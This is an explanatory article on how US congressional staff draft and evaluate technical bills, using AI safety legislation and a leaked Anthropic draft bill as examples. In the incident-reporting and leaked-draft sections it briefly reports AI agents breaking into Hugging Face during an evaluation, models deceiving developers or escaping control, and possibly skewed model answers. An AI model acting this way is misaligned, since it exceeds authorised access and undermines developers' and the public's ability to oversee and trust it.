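# Congressional staff as policy experts: how staffers evaluate technical bills and how expertise reaches lawmakers

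## Who the staff are and what they do with a bill

Congressional staff are the aides who work for the members and committees of the United States Congress. Voters elect the 435 representatives and 100 senators, who then choose their own aides. Staff answer constituents' letters, meet lobbyists, prepare hearings, advise on votes and write most of the bills that members introduce. Only the members' names appear on a bill, so it is hard for outsiders to see how much of the work aides did.

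That share matters more as the subject gets harder. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) describes the Kill Switch Act, a bill from the summer of 2026 that would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. Before supporting it, a member needs some idea of whether a company can do this once copies of a model are running on many customers' machines. The person who tries to find out is usually an aide with several other subjects to cover.

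### The personal office

Each member runs a personal office and sets its job titles, duties and pay. In the House, the law caps an office at 18 permanent full-time employees, plus up to four part-time or other special cases. The member pays them from a fixed annual budget, the Member Representational Allowance, which also covers rent and mail. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 6,680 people in House members' personal offices in 2023, or about 15 per member, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the home district.

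The offices are hierarchical. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, a study of House personal staff by two Harvard researchers, describe the usual arrangement. A chief of staff reports to the member and leads the directors of legislation, communications and outreach. The legislative director supervises the legislative assistants, each of whom handles a set of policy subjects. Below them, legislative correspondents answer constituents' mail and sometimes help with research or drafting. The chief's job is as much management as policy: in the advertisements collected for the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), members wanted someone to advise them on strategy and policy decisions, but also to hire, review salaries and run the budget. (The Congressional Research Service is Congress's own research agency.)

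| Job in a House personal office | Main work on policy | Median pay, 2025 | Median time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Advises the member, sets priorities, hires | $190,046 | 2.8 years |
| Legislative director | Leads the legislative staff | $122,657 | 1.7 years |
| Legislative assistant | Covers a set of subjects, drafts bills | $80,110 | 1.2 years |
| Legislative correspondent | Answers mail, does background research | $62,921 | 0.8 years |

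The pay figures, in 2026 dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). They are higher than the average of just under $45,000 that Kao and Ji report for 2016 to 2022, but the two are not comparable because the agency gives a separate figure for each job and sampled only people who held one title in one office for a whole calendar year, which leaves out newcomers and leavers. Pay has also risen. According to LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, the House increased personal-office budgets by 21% in 2022 and set a salary floor of $45,000, about the same as the earlier average. The ceiling for 2026 is $228,000. After inflation, the median legislative assistant earned about 18% more in 2025 than in 2016, while the median chief of staff earned 7% less.

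LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* (2026) puts the median salary across all jobs at $70,882 in the House and $80,215 in the Senate. LegiStorm, which compiles congressional payroll records, calculated both medians before it had data for the last quarter, when offices tend to pay bonuses.

### How long they stay

The official figures on tenure are older. The Congressional Research Service calculated the medians in the table from House payroll records for 2006 to 2016. On average over those years, 41% of legislative assistants had been in the job for less than a year and only 5% for five years or more. These figures understate experience somewhat, because the count restarts when an aide changes title and because many of the people counted had not yet left the job. Kao and Ji avoid the first problem by also measuring an aide's total time in Congress. They find that aides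 keep a title for 1.3 years on average and stay in Congress for just over two.

Part of this churn comes from the structure of the office. Because the budget is fixed and the number of staff is capped, a legislative assistant can rarely become a legislative director until the incumbent leaves, so ambitious aides look for the promotion in another member's office. Congress keeps the expertise of an aide who moves this way, though the first office loses it. The usual measure of turnover does not distinguish these moves from departures from Congress. As LegiStorm's *About Turnover* explains, the company adds up the annual salaries of everyone who left an office during a period and divides by the salaries the office actually paid, so losing a chief of staff counts for more than losing a junior aide. On this index, House offices averaged 0.72 in 2025 and Senate offices 0.29.

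House staff turnover has been higher in other years. In 2021 it was the highest in decades, according to Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022), and 2022 was the second-worst year since at least 2001, despite the bigger budgets. The 2025 figure also needs caution because LegiStorm attributes much of the turnover among Republicans to moves into the executive branch after President Trump's election. Other aides left government, and 755 former congressional employees registered as lobbyists that year, over 45% more than in 2024. Turnover also comes from members leaving, since the whole office closes when they do. By April 2026, 56 members had decided to step down, the most in over three decades, according to Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026).

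Omar Awan spent 22 years in the House's administrative office and now runs a firm that analyses its payroll data. In *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), he told appropriators that turnover takes up time in training replacements, loses expertise and reduces the capacity to legislate. He also complained that members set pay and staffing office by office with no common benchmark. He has a commercial interest here, but his figures on the most junior jobs are useful. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, he finds that the House had 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025. Interns and other temporary staff have filled the gap and now supply about 19% of the capacity of members' offices, close behind legislative staff at 21%. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or come back to it.

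Members have also been shifting money away from policy work. For *Ideological Sabotage, Party Competition, and the Decline in Legislative Capacity*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues coded 236,000 quarterly payroll records. They found that the median House office spent 27.1% of its allowance on legislative staff in the Congress that began in 1995, and 18.3% in the one that began in 2013. Both parties made this shift, and much of the money went to communications and constituent service instead.

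### Committee staff

Committees employ a second, more specialised group, led by a staff director. The director oversees counsels, who are lawyers, and professional staff members, who handle particular subjects. They earn more than their counterparts in personal offices. *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports median pay of $120,873 for professional staff members and $78,605 for legislative assistants.

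The two parties hire separately on each committee. In September 2025, for example, the Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, then in the minority, advertised for a counsel or professional staff member in *Member and Committee Openings* (2025), the bulletin of the House Vacancy Announcement and Placement Service (HVAPS). They wanted someone who could explain technical and policy issues clearly and who would prepare hearings and draft statements, memos and letters. Irwin notes that the majority party hires most of a committee's staff, so an election that changes control of the House also replaces most of its specialists. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that a change of committee leadership can end jobs abruptly.

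There are few of these specialists. Using House telephone directories, Petersen counted 1,891 committee staff in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38%. Personal offices grew slightly over the same period. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich carried out a promise to cut committee staff by a third, and their number fell from 1,947 to 1,258. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation, had 88 staff in 2023 to cover everything from drug pricing to telecommunications.

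### The path of a bill

A bill usually starts in one or more personal offices. The legislative assistant who covers the subject studies the problem, talks to the groups with a stake in it and prepares a proposal. Nonpartisan lawyers in the legislative counsel's office then turn the proposal into statutory text. Occasionally a lobbyist provides a finished draft, which the aide may change before the member moves it forward. The legislative director and chief of staff decide with the member whether the bill deserves the office's time. Kao and Ji suggest that personal aides have their largest effect at this stage because other people lead most later stages.

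Introducing a bill means formally filing it. If several offices wrote it together, their members become its original co-sponsors. The aides then seek more co-sponsors by persuading their counterparts in other offices before any member hears the argument. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, reached this stage at the end of June 2026.

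In the House, the Speaker then refers the bill to the committee of jurisdiction, the one with authority over its subject, on the advice of the parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules. Control passes from the sponsor's office to the committee, whose chair decides whether the bill goes any further. Most bills never leave committee. Expertise on a committee does not help if the committee has no authority to act on bills. The House's select committee on China has a team of technology staff, as Irwin points out, but it cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor.

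If the chair takes the bill up, the committee may hold a hearing, at which outside witnesses testify and answer questions. Committee staff do most of the preparation. They find witnesses, write the background memo and draft the chair's opening statement, while the minority's staff do the same for their side. Personal aides are involved mainly when the member they work for sits on the committee and needs questions to ask.

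At the markup, the committee goes through the text, debates amendments and votes on whether to report the bill to the full House. Committee staff again lead the work, negotiating changes beforehand and advising members during the session on what an amendment would do. By the end, committee staff who did not write the bill may well know it best. The sponsor's aide can lobby for the original wording but has no formal part in the decision.

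On the floor, the most influential staff work for the party leaders, who control which bills come up and coordinate the votes. This group is small, with 188 people working in House leadership offices in 2023. Most members did not work on the bill and rely on their leaders' guidance. Crosson and colleagues argue that this has changed the job of a member's personal aide, who once needed to understand procedure and negotiate a bill's text but now mostly tracks issues and passes the leadership's recommendation on to the member.

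A bill that passes the House goes to the Senate, where another committee and another set of aides review it from the beginning. To save time, sponsors sometimes have a senator introduce the same bill while the House is still considering theirs, so two personal offices, one in each chamber, have to keep the texts aligned. Both chambers must approve identical wording before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.

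### How technical knowledge reaches a member

Personal aides cover AI alongside many other subjects because each office has so few of them. Kao and Ji find that about a quarter of House personal staff hold legislative jobs at any one time. In an office of 15, that is three or four people to cover taxes, farming, defence, health, immigration and whatever else comes to a vote. Job advertisements for counsels in members' offices, nearly all in the Senate, asked for someone to follow between three and nine policy areas. House offices are smaller, so their aides are unlikely to cover fewer areas.

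Crosson and colleagues write that a good legislative aide in the traditional office understood not only policy but also procedure, how a vote would look to key interests in the district, and what the member would and would not give up in a negotiation. The last two are specific to one member, so an aide who changes offices has to learn them again. Median time in the job is about a year, so an aide who arrives knowing little about AI has limited time to learn it and strong reasons to learn other things first.

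Most offices rely on committee staff to fill the gap. According to Irwin, who covers AI policy for the publication Transformer, committee staff prepare briefings for their committee's members, and each member's personal aides then interpret the briefing and adjust it to that member's priorities. Moran told her that in every other office, the person assigned to AI also has several other responsibilities. His office is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI, and it appears to be the first House member's office to do so.

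This is a reporter's account of how things typically work, and it does not rule out other channels, including the support agencies and outside advisers. If the account is broadly right, a briefing reaches the member only after an aide has decided which parts matter, and the aide may not be able to tell a technical objection from a political one. It would also mean that members who do not sit on the relevant committee get less of the briefing, although their floor votes count just as much.

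### Extensions of the member, or actors in their own right

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how much power of their own this gives staff. One school regards aides as extensions of the member. In 1981, Robert Salisbury and Kenneth Shepsle described each member's office as an enterprise headed by the member, and later researchers in this school have treated aides as bound to their employers. The member hires aides, can dismiss them and answers to voters for their work, so they have good reason to write what the member wants. Research on lobbying fits this view, suggesting that clients value former aides chiefly for their connection to the member they worked for.

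The other school holds that staff have some autonomy and can originate policy as well as carry it out. Its proponents argue that busy members see a bill after an aide has chosen the problem, the sources and the first wording, so they cannot easily tell what the aide left out. Aides also do not face election, so they escape some of the pressure on their employers, and some representatives have told researchers that they do not consider ideology when they hire. Kao and Ji, who call the two positions "pawns" and "puppetmasters", note that most of the research behind them has been qualitative.

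Both schools accept that staff write the bills, but they disagree about whether replacing a staffer would change which bills a member sponsors. On the first view, a new legislative assistant would produce much the same bills for the same member, perhaps better drafted. On the second, the member might sponsor different bills altogether.

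## Turning an idea into bill text

A member's instruction to an aide usually leaves most of the bill undecided. "Do something about AI accidents" could lead to a reporting duty, a safety standard or a research programme, and each needs different text. The aide has to find out which the member wants, then preserve that choice as lawyers, agencies, companies and other offices suggest changes.

### From instruction to introduction

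The aide normally starts with a policy memo that describes the problem, the main options and who is likely to support or oppose each. The member, or the legislative director on the member's behalf, picks an option. Disagreements about policy are much easier to settle in a two-page memo than in thirty pages of statutory text.

Next, the aide searches existing law and earlier bills to learn whether an agency already has the power the member wants to give it, whether states have acted, and whether another member has introduced a bill worth copying. Most proposals deal with matters on which Congress has already legislated, according to the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, so the drafter must fit the new text to existing law or risk unintended consequences. Copying from earlier bills is normal. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI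 Act* notes that the act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), reuses text from several earlier bipartisan bills.

The aide then sends a request to legislative counsel. A lawyer there replies with questions and a first draft, and the two exchange versions until the text does what the member asked for.

Once the draft is stable, the aide shows it to outsiders. Agencies that would have to carry out the bill can advise on whether it would work, advice that Congress calls technical assistance. Companies, advocacy groups and academics comment too. Some offices circulate the text privately, while others publish a discussion draft to get feedback before introducing the bill, as LawAI, a legal think tank, explains. Obernolte and Trahan published one. LawAI also says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that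 displaced state AI laws.

On July 23 the two members and four co-sponsors introduced the core of their 269-page draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would put developers of the most advanced models under federal oversight. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the time between draft and introduction at seven weeks and describes that as fast for Congress on any subject.

Drafting continues after introduction. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This change would affect who may regulate AI developers, although it might alter only a few lines of the bill.

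### What legislative counsel decides

In an archived description of its work, the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel calls itself strictly nonpartisan and says it does not make policy. Any senator or Senate aide may ask for help, and the office keeps the request confidential. It deals with the public only through senators, so a company that wants the office's lawyers to work on its proposal has to persuade a senator's office to submit it.

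The lawyers decide questions of form and legal effect. They work out where a provision belongs in existing law, which statutes it must amend, how to order and word it, and whether it runs into constitutional limits. The aide chooses whom the bill covers, what it requires and how heavy the penalties are. In practice these questions overlap, because a lawyer often cannot finish a sentence without a decision that the memo did not contain, such as whether "developer" includes a company that adapts someone else's model. If the aide has no view, the lawyer may take the answer from whatever similar statute is at hand.

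Shobe (2014), a legal scholar who spoke with congressional staff about drafting, describes the growing influence of legislative counsel. Two law professors, Gluck and Bressman (2013), provide the largest body of evidence on the subject. They surveyed 137 congressional staff from both parties, both chambers and several committees, asking 171 questions according to the review site Jotwell. They wanted to test the assumptions judges make about drafters when interpreting statutes. Judges use rules of thumb, or canons, such as the presumption that Congress does not waste words.

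Drafters knew some of these rules and wrote with them in mind. Gluck and Bressman call those rules "feedback canons". One was the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so an aide who wants the Commerce Department to settle the meaning of "dangerous" should now write that power into the bill. Some of the judges' other assumptions looked mistaken. Staff regarded committee reports, which committees publish to explain bills, as at least as important as the statutory text for understanding a bill.

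*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck's second article, covers what the staff brought up unprompted. Many said that personnel, structure and process shaped the details of a bill more than judges' rules for interpreting statutes did. They pointed to the division of work among committees and the central role of nonpartisan professional staff. When different committees write parts of a large bill, the same word can end up with two meanings.

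*The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (Nourse and Schacter, 2002), an earlier case study, reached a similar result for the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose aides are mostly lawyers and so should have known the courts' rules for interpreting statutes. It found that drafters generally knew these rules but did not apply them systematically, and that aides, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the text rather than senators.

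Both surveys depend on what staff say about their own work. Manning (2015) finds the larger survey's results illuminating but argues that they do not overcome doubts about whether a legislature has a single intention for courts to discover. The views of 137 aides cannot show what a majority of members meant when they voted. The surveys are stronger evidence of how staff produce bill text.

### A worked example: reporting dangerous incidents

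A member might want a law saying that "developers must report dangerous incidents". That sentence would be unenforceable because a company couldn't tell whether the duty applied to it or how to comply. The member's aide has to settle five points before legislative counsel can turn the idea into operative text, which creates a legal duty.

**Who must report.** California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and a threshold on its own may cover small firms. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested a second test: the developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above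 $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The research test matters because a well-funded lab may build a powerful model before it has much to sell.

**What counts as an incident.** The framework that Anthropic published lists four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or malicious tampering with them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
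- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The aide can check the list against a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. A break-in like that might not injure anyone, so it could fall outside the third category. If the member wants to hear about such cases, the aide has to include unauthorised access to outside systems in the list.

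A bill that requires reports has to say who receives them. SB 53 sends them to the governor's office, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A federal bill needs a federal recipient, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both give the leading role to the Commerce Department. The choice of agency can also affect which committee gets the bill.

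The bill must set a deadline for reporting an incident. California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline gives officials more time to react but produces less detailed reports, so the aide might ask for a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account later. The bill must also define when the reporting period begins. If it begins only when the company learns of the incident, the company has an incentive not to look for incidents.

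**Penalties.** A fixed fine that would hurt a small developer may not deter a large one. Anthropic's framework ties civil penalties to global revenue. With a 1% cap, a company with $500 million in revenue would risk a fine of up to $5 million, and one with $50 billion would risk up to $500 million.

With those choices made, the text might read:

> (a) *Duty to report.* A covered developer shall notify the Secretary of Commerce of each critical safety incident not later than 72 hours after the developer learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the incident, and shall submit a full written account not later than 30 days after that notice.
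>
> (b) *Covered developer.* The term "covered developer" means a person that has trained an artificial intelligence model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, in the preceding calendar year, received more than $500,000,000 in revenue from artificial intelligence or spent more than $1,000,000,000 on artificial intelligence research.
>
> (c) *Critical safety incident.* The term "critical safety incident" means an event in which (1) a person obtains or alters the weights of such a model without authorization; (2) such a model gains access to a computer system without the authorization of the system's owner; or (3) loss of control of such a model causes death or bodily injury.
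>
> (d) *Civil penalty.* If a covered developer violates subsection (a), the Attorney General may bring a civil action to recover a penalty of not more than 1 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue for the preceding year.

Legislative counsel could rewrite every line of this draft without changing the policy, but the aide is responsible for what the draft omits. For example, it leaves out deception by a model because a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it had happened. It also doesn't address state law, so a developer might have to report the same incident to both California and the federal government. The aide would still have to check the finished text for loopholes and drafting errors before the bill is introduced.

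### Text from outside

An aide who has been in the job for a year and covers six other subjects is unlikely to write these definitions alone. The quickest solution is to ask a company or advocacy group for text. The outsider may also know things the aide does not, such as how long an engineer needs to confirm that someone has stolen a model. The aide also learns more from a draft than from a meeting, because a group that supports "strong reporting rules" in conversation has to specify a threshold and a deadline on paper.

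*The Origins of Legislation*, a law review article, distinguishes bills written by the executive branch, bills written by private parties and bills the two write together. Some outsiders publish model bills that any member of Congress may adopt. One example is Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which includes the formal enacting words that open an act of Congress. The draft also included a three-year "national learning period" intended to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules, so an office that adopted it for the transparency provisions would also have had to decide whether to keep the learning period.

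A careful aide compares outside text with earlier bills, asks the author's opponents what is wrong with it, keeps the useful definitions and sends the result through legislative counsel. An aide who lets someone else choose the starting point still loses some independence. The aide can strike out a clause that looks bad, but a missing clause is harder to notice, especially for someone new to the subject.

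### The leaked Anthropic draft

This exchange became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft AI safety bill to congressional offices and published the text. Rijo describes a 37-page document headed "Discussion Draft" and marked as last edited on September 29. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and brackets or blanks for penalty amounts. It never names Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

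Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated AI research that makes these dangers worse. Outside evaluators would assess developers every 180 days, and states would lose the power to set rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

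The threshold in Anthropic's draft AI safety bill applies to the new court order, not to the draft's other duties. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore overstated the threshold's effect when it concluded that the government could not regulate a model that threatened only a few lives. The draft also preserves powers the government has under other laws, as Exame notes.

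Specialists found more serious problems when they compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. That bill would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and be paid by the labs they assess, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Government officials might have little other information about what happens inside a lab, so weak audits would also weaken any case Commerce could bring to court.

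The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not also tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He argued that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would limit state courts as well. Hashim also criticised the draft's rigidity. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules after the states lost their powers.

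Some of the draft's defenders also criticized it. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock also made the best argument for the draft's limits on government power, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad emergency and rulemaking powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The limits may therefore be sensible protection against abuse, but they also serve the company's interests, and an aide could not tell from the text alone which motive had produced them.

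The draft sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks complained that this could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied for the company on October 18. Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of offices already working on the issue. He defended a meaningful legal standard for suspending a model, but accepted that it must not be so high that the government never uses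 the power. He said that the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and said the company was considering how to stop labs from seeking out lenient ones.

He conceded more on state law, saying the company would revise the preemption wording because it was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that remark. In June, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker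 than existing state law.

Mowshowitz rejected the reply, arguing that Anthropic should not have offered so weak a text as a starting point. He also wrote that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the draft's thresholds. That complaint is weaker, because Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

Anthropic's position moved further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go beyond them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wanted the government to be able to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. An office that had copied the September text would then have been sponsoring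 tighter limits on the states than the company was asking for.

After the draft leaked, the offices that held it got a free review from several specialists within days. A draft that stays private gets no such review unless an aide arranges one, and aides who are short of time are the most likely to skip it. Those aides may also hear often from the draft's author. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

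### AI tools in the drafting room

Staff can also ask an AI model for a first draft. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution with text from ChatGPT and called it the first federal legislation written by AI. McQue points out in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no rule requires a human to draft a bill. Bullock, possibly joking, credited the leaked draft to Anthropic's own model, writing that "Claude is a pretty good legislative drafter". He offered no evidence for this, and he noticed a few clear mistakes in the draft.

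Each chamber sets its own rules for these tools. In the Senate, the sergeant at arms, who oversees cybersecurity, allows staff to use chat versions of Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. The Senate has not authorised agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and AI platforms may not independently open Senate drives or email. In the House, the chief administrative officer sets the rules, which permit tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for specified uses, a House aide told NPR.

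Daniel Schuman, who directs the American Governance Institute, a think tank on government institutions, agrees that data could leak through such tools. He also thinks the sergeant at arms has an incentive to refuse, because officials take the blame if something goes wrong. The restriction hampers work on AI legislation in particular, since Senate aides are helping to write rules for agents they cannot use at work.

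The Congressional Research Service, which summarises each bill, ran the best-known test of AI on legislative work to try to clear its backlog of summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, described the test at a hearing on June 25, 2026, announced in the Committee on House Administration's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). Over two years, the agency tried six models on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised models and five technical staff.

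The result is a good reason to check such summaries before publishing them, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do now. The pass rate covers six models over two years, so it combines older systems with newer ones, and AI improved rapidly in that period. It also doesn't show how much work a failed summary needed. A summary with one wrong date might still save an analyst an hour, while one that got the bill's main provision wrong could take more time to fix than it saved. The agency plans to test five tools in fiscal 2027, including ChatGPT and Claude.

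Staff are already using AI without waiting for the results. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida said that "most staff" use it, after her office sent the House Rules Committee a summary of one of her amendments that still contained the words "Claude responded". No harm was reported, but the slip suggests that nobody in her office read the summary carefully before sending it.

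A more serious error would be harder to notice. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state legislator who uses AI for research and early drafts, told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists using it to write polished amendments. If a committee chair accepted one directly, it could become law without a lawyer reviewing it. She knew of no case of this happening. She also worries that AI companies could skew their models' answers towards their own policy interests, though when she asked a model about the risks of AI, the answer included evidence of them.

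## Judging whether a bill is meant to pass

A legislative assistant cannot read every bill that other offices ask the member to support, so the assistant first sorts them on political grounds, asking whether each bill could become law and whether its sponsor is trying to pass it. The answers can differ, since a sponsor may badly want a law that no committee chair will take up. Another sponsor may introduce a popular idea mainly to have something to show voters. Congressional staff call this second kind a messaging bill, which states a position without a serious expectation of passage.

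### How often bills become law

The latest complete Congress, the 118th, sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Its members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, or about 23 a day, according to the combined totals of two tables in the Congressional Record, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). (A joint resolution can become law in the same way as a bill.) The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws from the first session, and the Archives' list for the second session has 240. That makes 274 laws, or 1.7% of what members introduced.

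Committees reported 1,404 of these measures, about 8.5%, in the chamber where they began. If every law had come from that group, about one reported bill in five would have become law. The true rate is lower because some bills become law without being reported. For example, the 2023 bill to raise the debt ceiling became law five days after it was introduced, and no committee reported it. The jump from 1.7% to nearly 20% also exaggerates the effect of a committee vote, since chairs tend to take up bills that already have support.

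The 118th Congress was also unusual in enacting the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). And a count of laws is a poor measure of their weight, since a two-page act on hunting and fishing by the Siletz tribes counts the same as a 240-page act on water projects. The largest distortion comes from bills that Congress passes inside other bills. Howerter (2024) notes in *2023 congressional recap* that his tally of enacted bills leaves these out, and the official figures do too. A sponsor whose whole text ends up in a defence act has succeeded, though the original bill still appears to have failed.

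The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted AI bill on August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, but does not regulate the developers of advanced models.

### Reading the signs

An aide can improve on the base rate by looking at who is behind a bill and where it has gone. The sponsor's committee seat is the quickest thing to check. A member of the committee of jurisdiction can press the chair in person and offer amendments at the markup. The seat helps more if the sponsor is in the majority, because the chair comes from that party. A sponsor's reputation on the subject is a poor substitute for a seat. Obernolte belongs to the majority and chaired the House task force on AI in the last Congress, but his AI Whistleblower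 Protection Act went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had not received a markup by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Co-sponsors from both parties show that members of each were willing to be associated with the idea, but co-sponsoring does not oblige a member to vote for the bill or work on it. Obernolte and Lieu, a Democrat, also introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and it had not had a markup either. Which members co-sponsor a bill matters more than how many parties they represent. Two majority members of the committee with jurisdiction may help a bill more than twenty members outside it.

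A companion bill in the other chamber shows that a senator and a representative have agreed on a text, but not that either chamber will act on it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act a day apart in September 2026, and both remained in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The second chamber can also stop a modest bill that passed the first easily, such as one that would have the Department of Homeland Security assess how terrorists might use generative AI. A House committee reported that bill in September 2025, according to CongressDocket's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The House took it up that November under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. It then went to a Senate committee, where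 it remained as of June 2026.

Party leaders' positions are the best guide to whether a bill will move in the next few months, because leaders schedule the votes. In mid-September 2026, ten members from both parties publicly asked Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to take up AI legislation immediately. Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes and the House left early for a recess that would last through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). A public letter like this may mean that the signatories had no promise of a vote.

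A leader negotiating over the text is better evidence that a bill is meant to pass. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working that month on an AI safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Unnamed people with knowledge of the talks called it the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election. Thune's involvement was a strong sign, but their opinion was a weaker one because people close to a negotiation often have reason to exaggerate its chances. Even with Thune involved, the House recess left almost no time for the bill.

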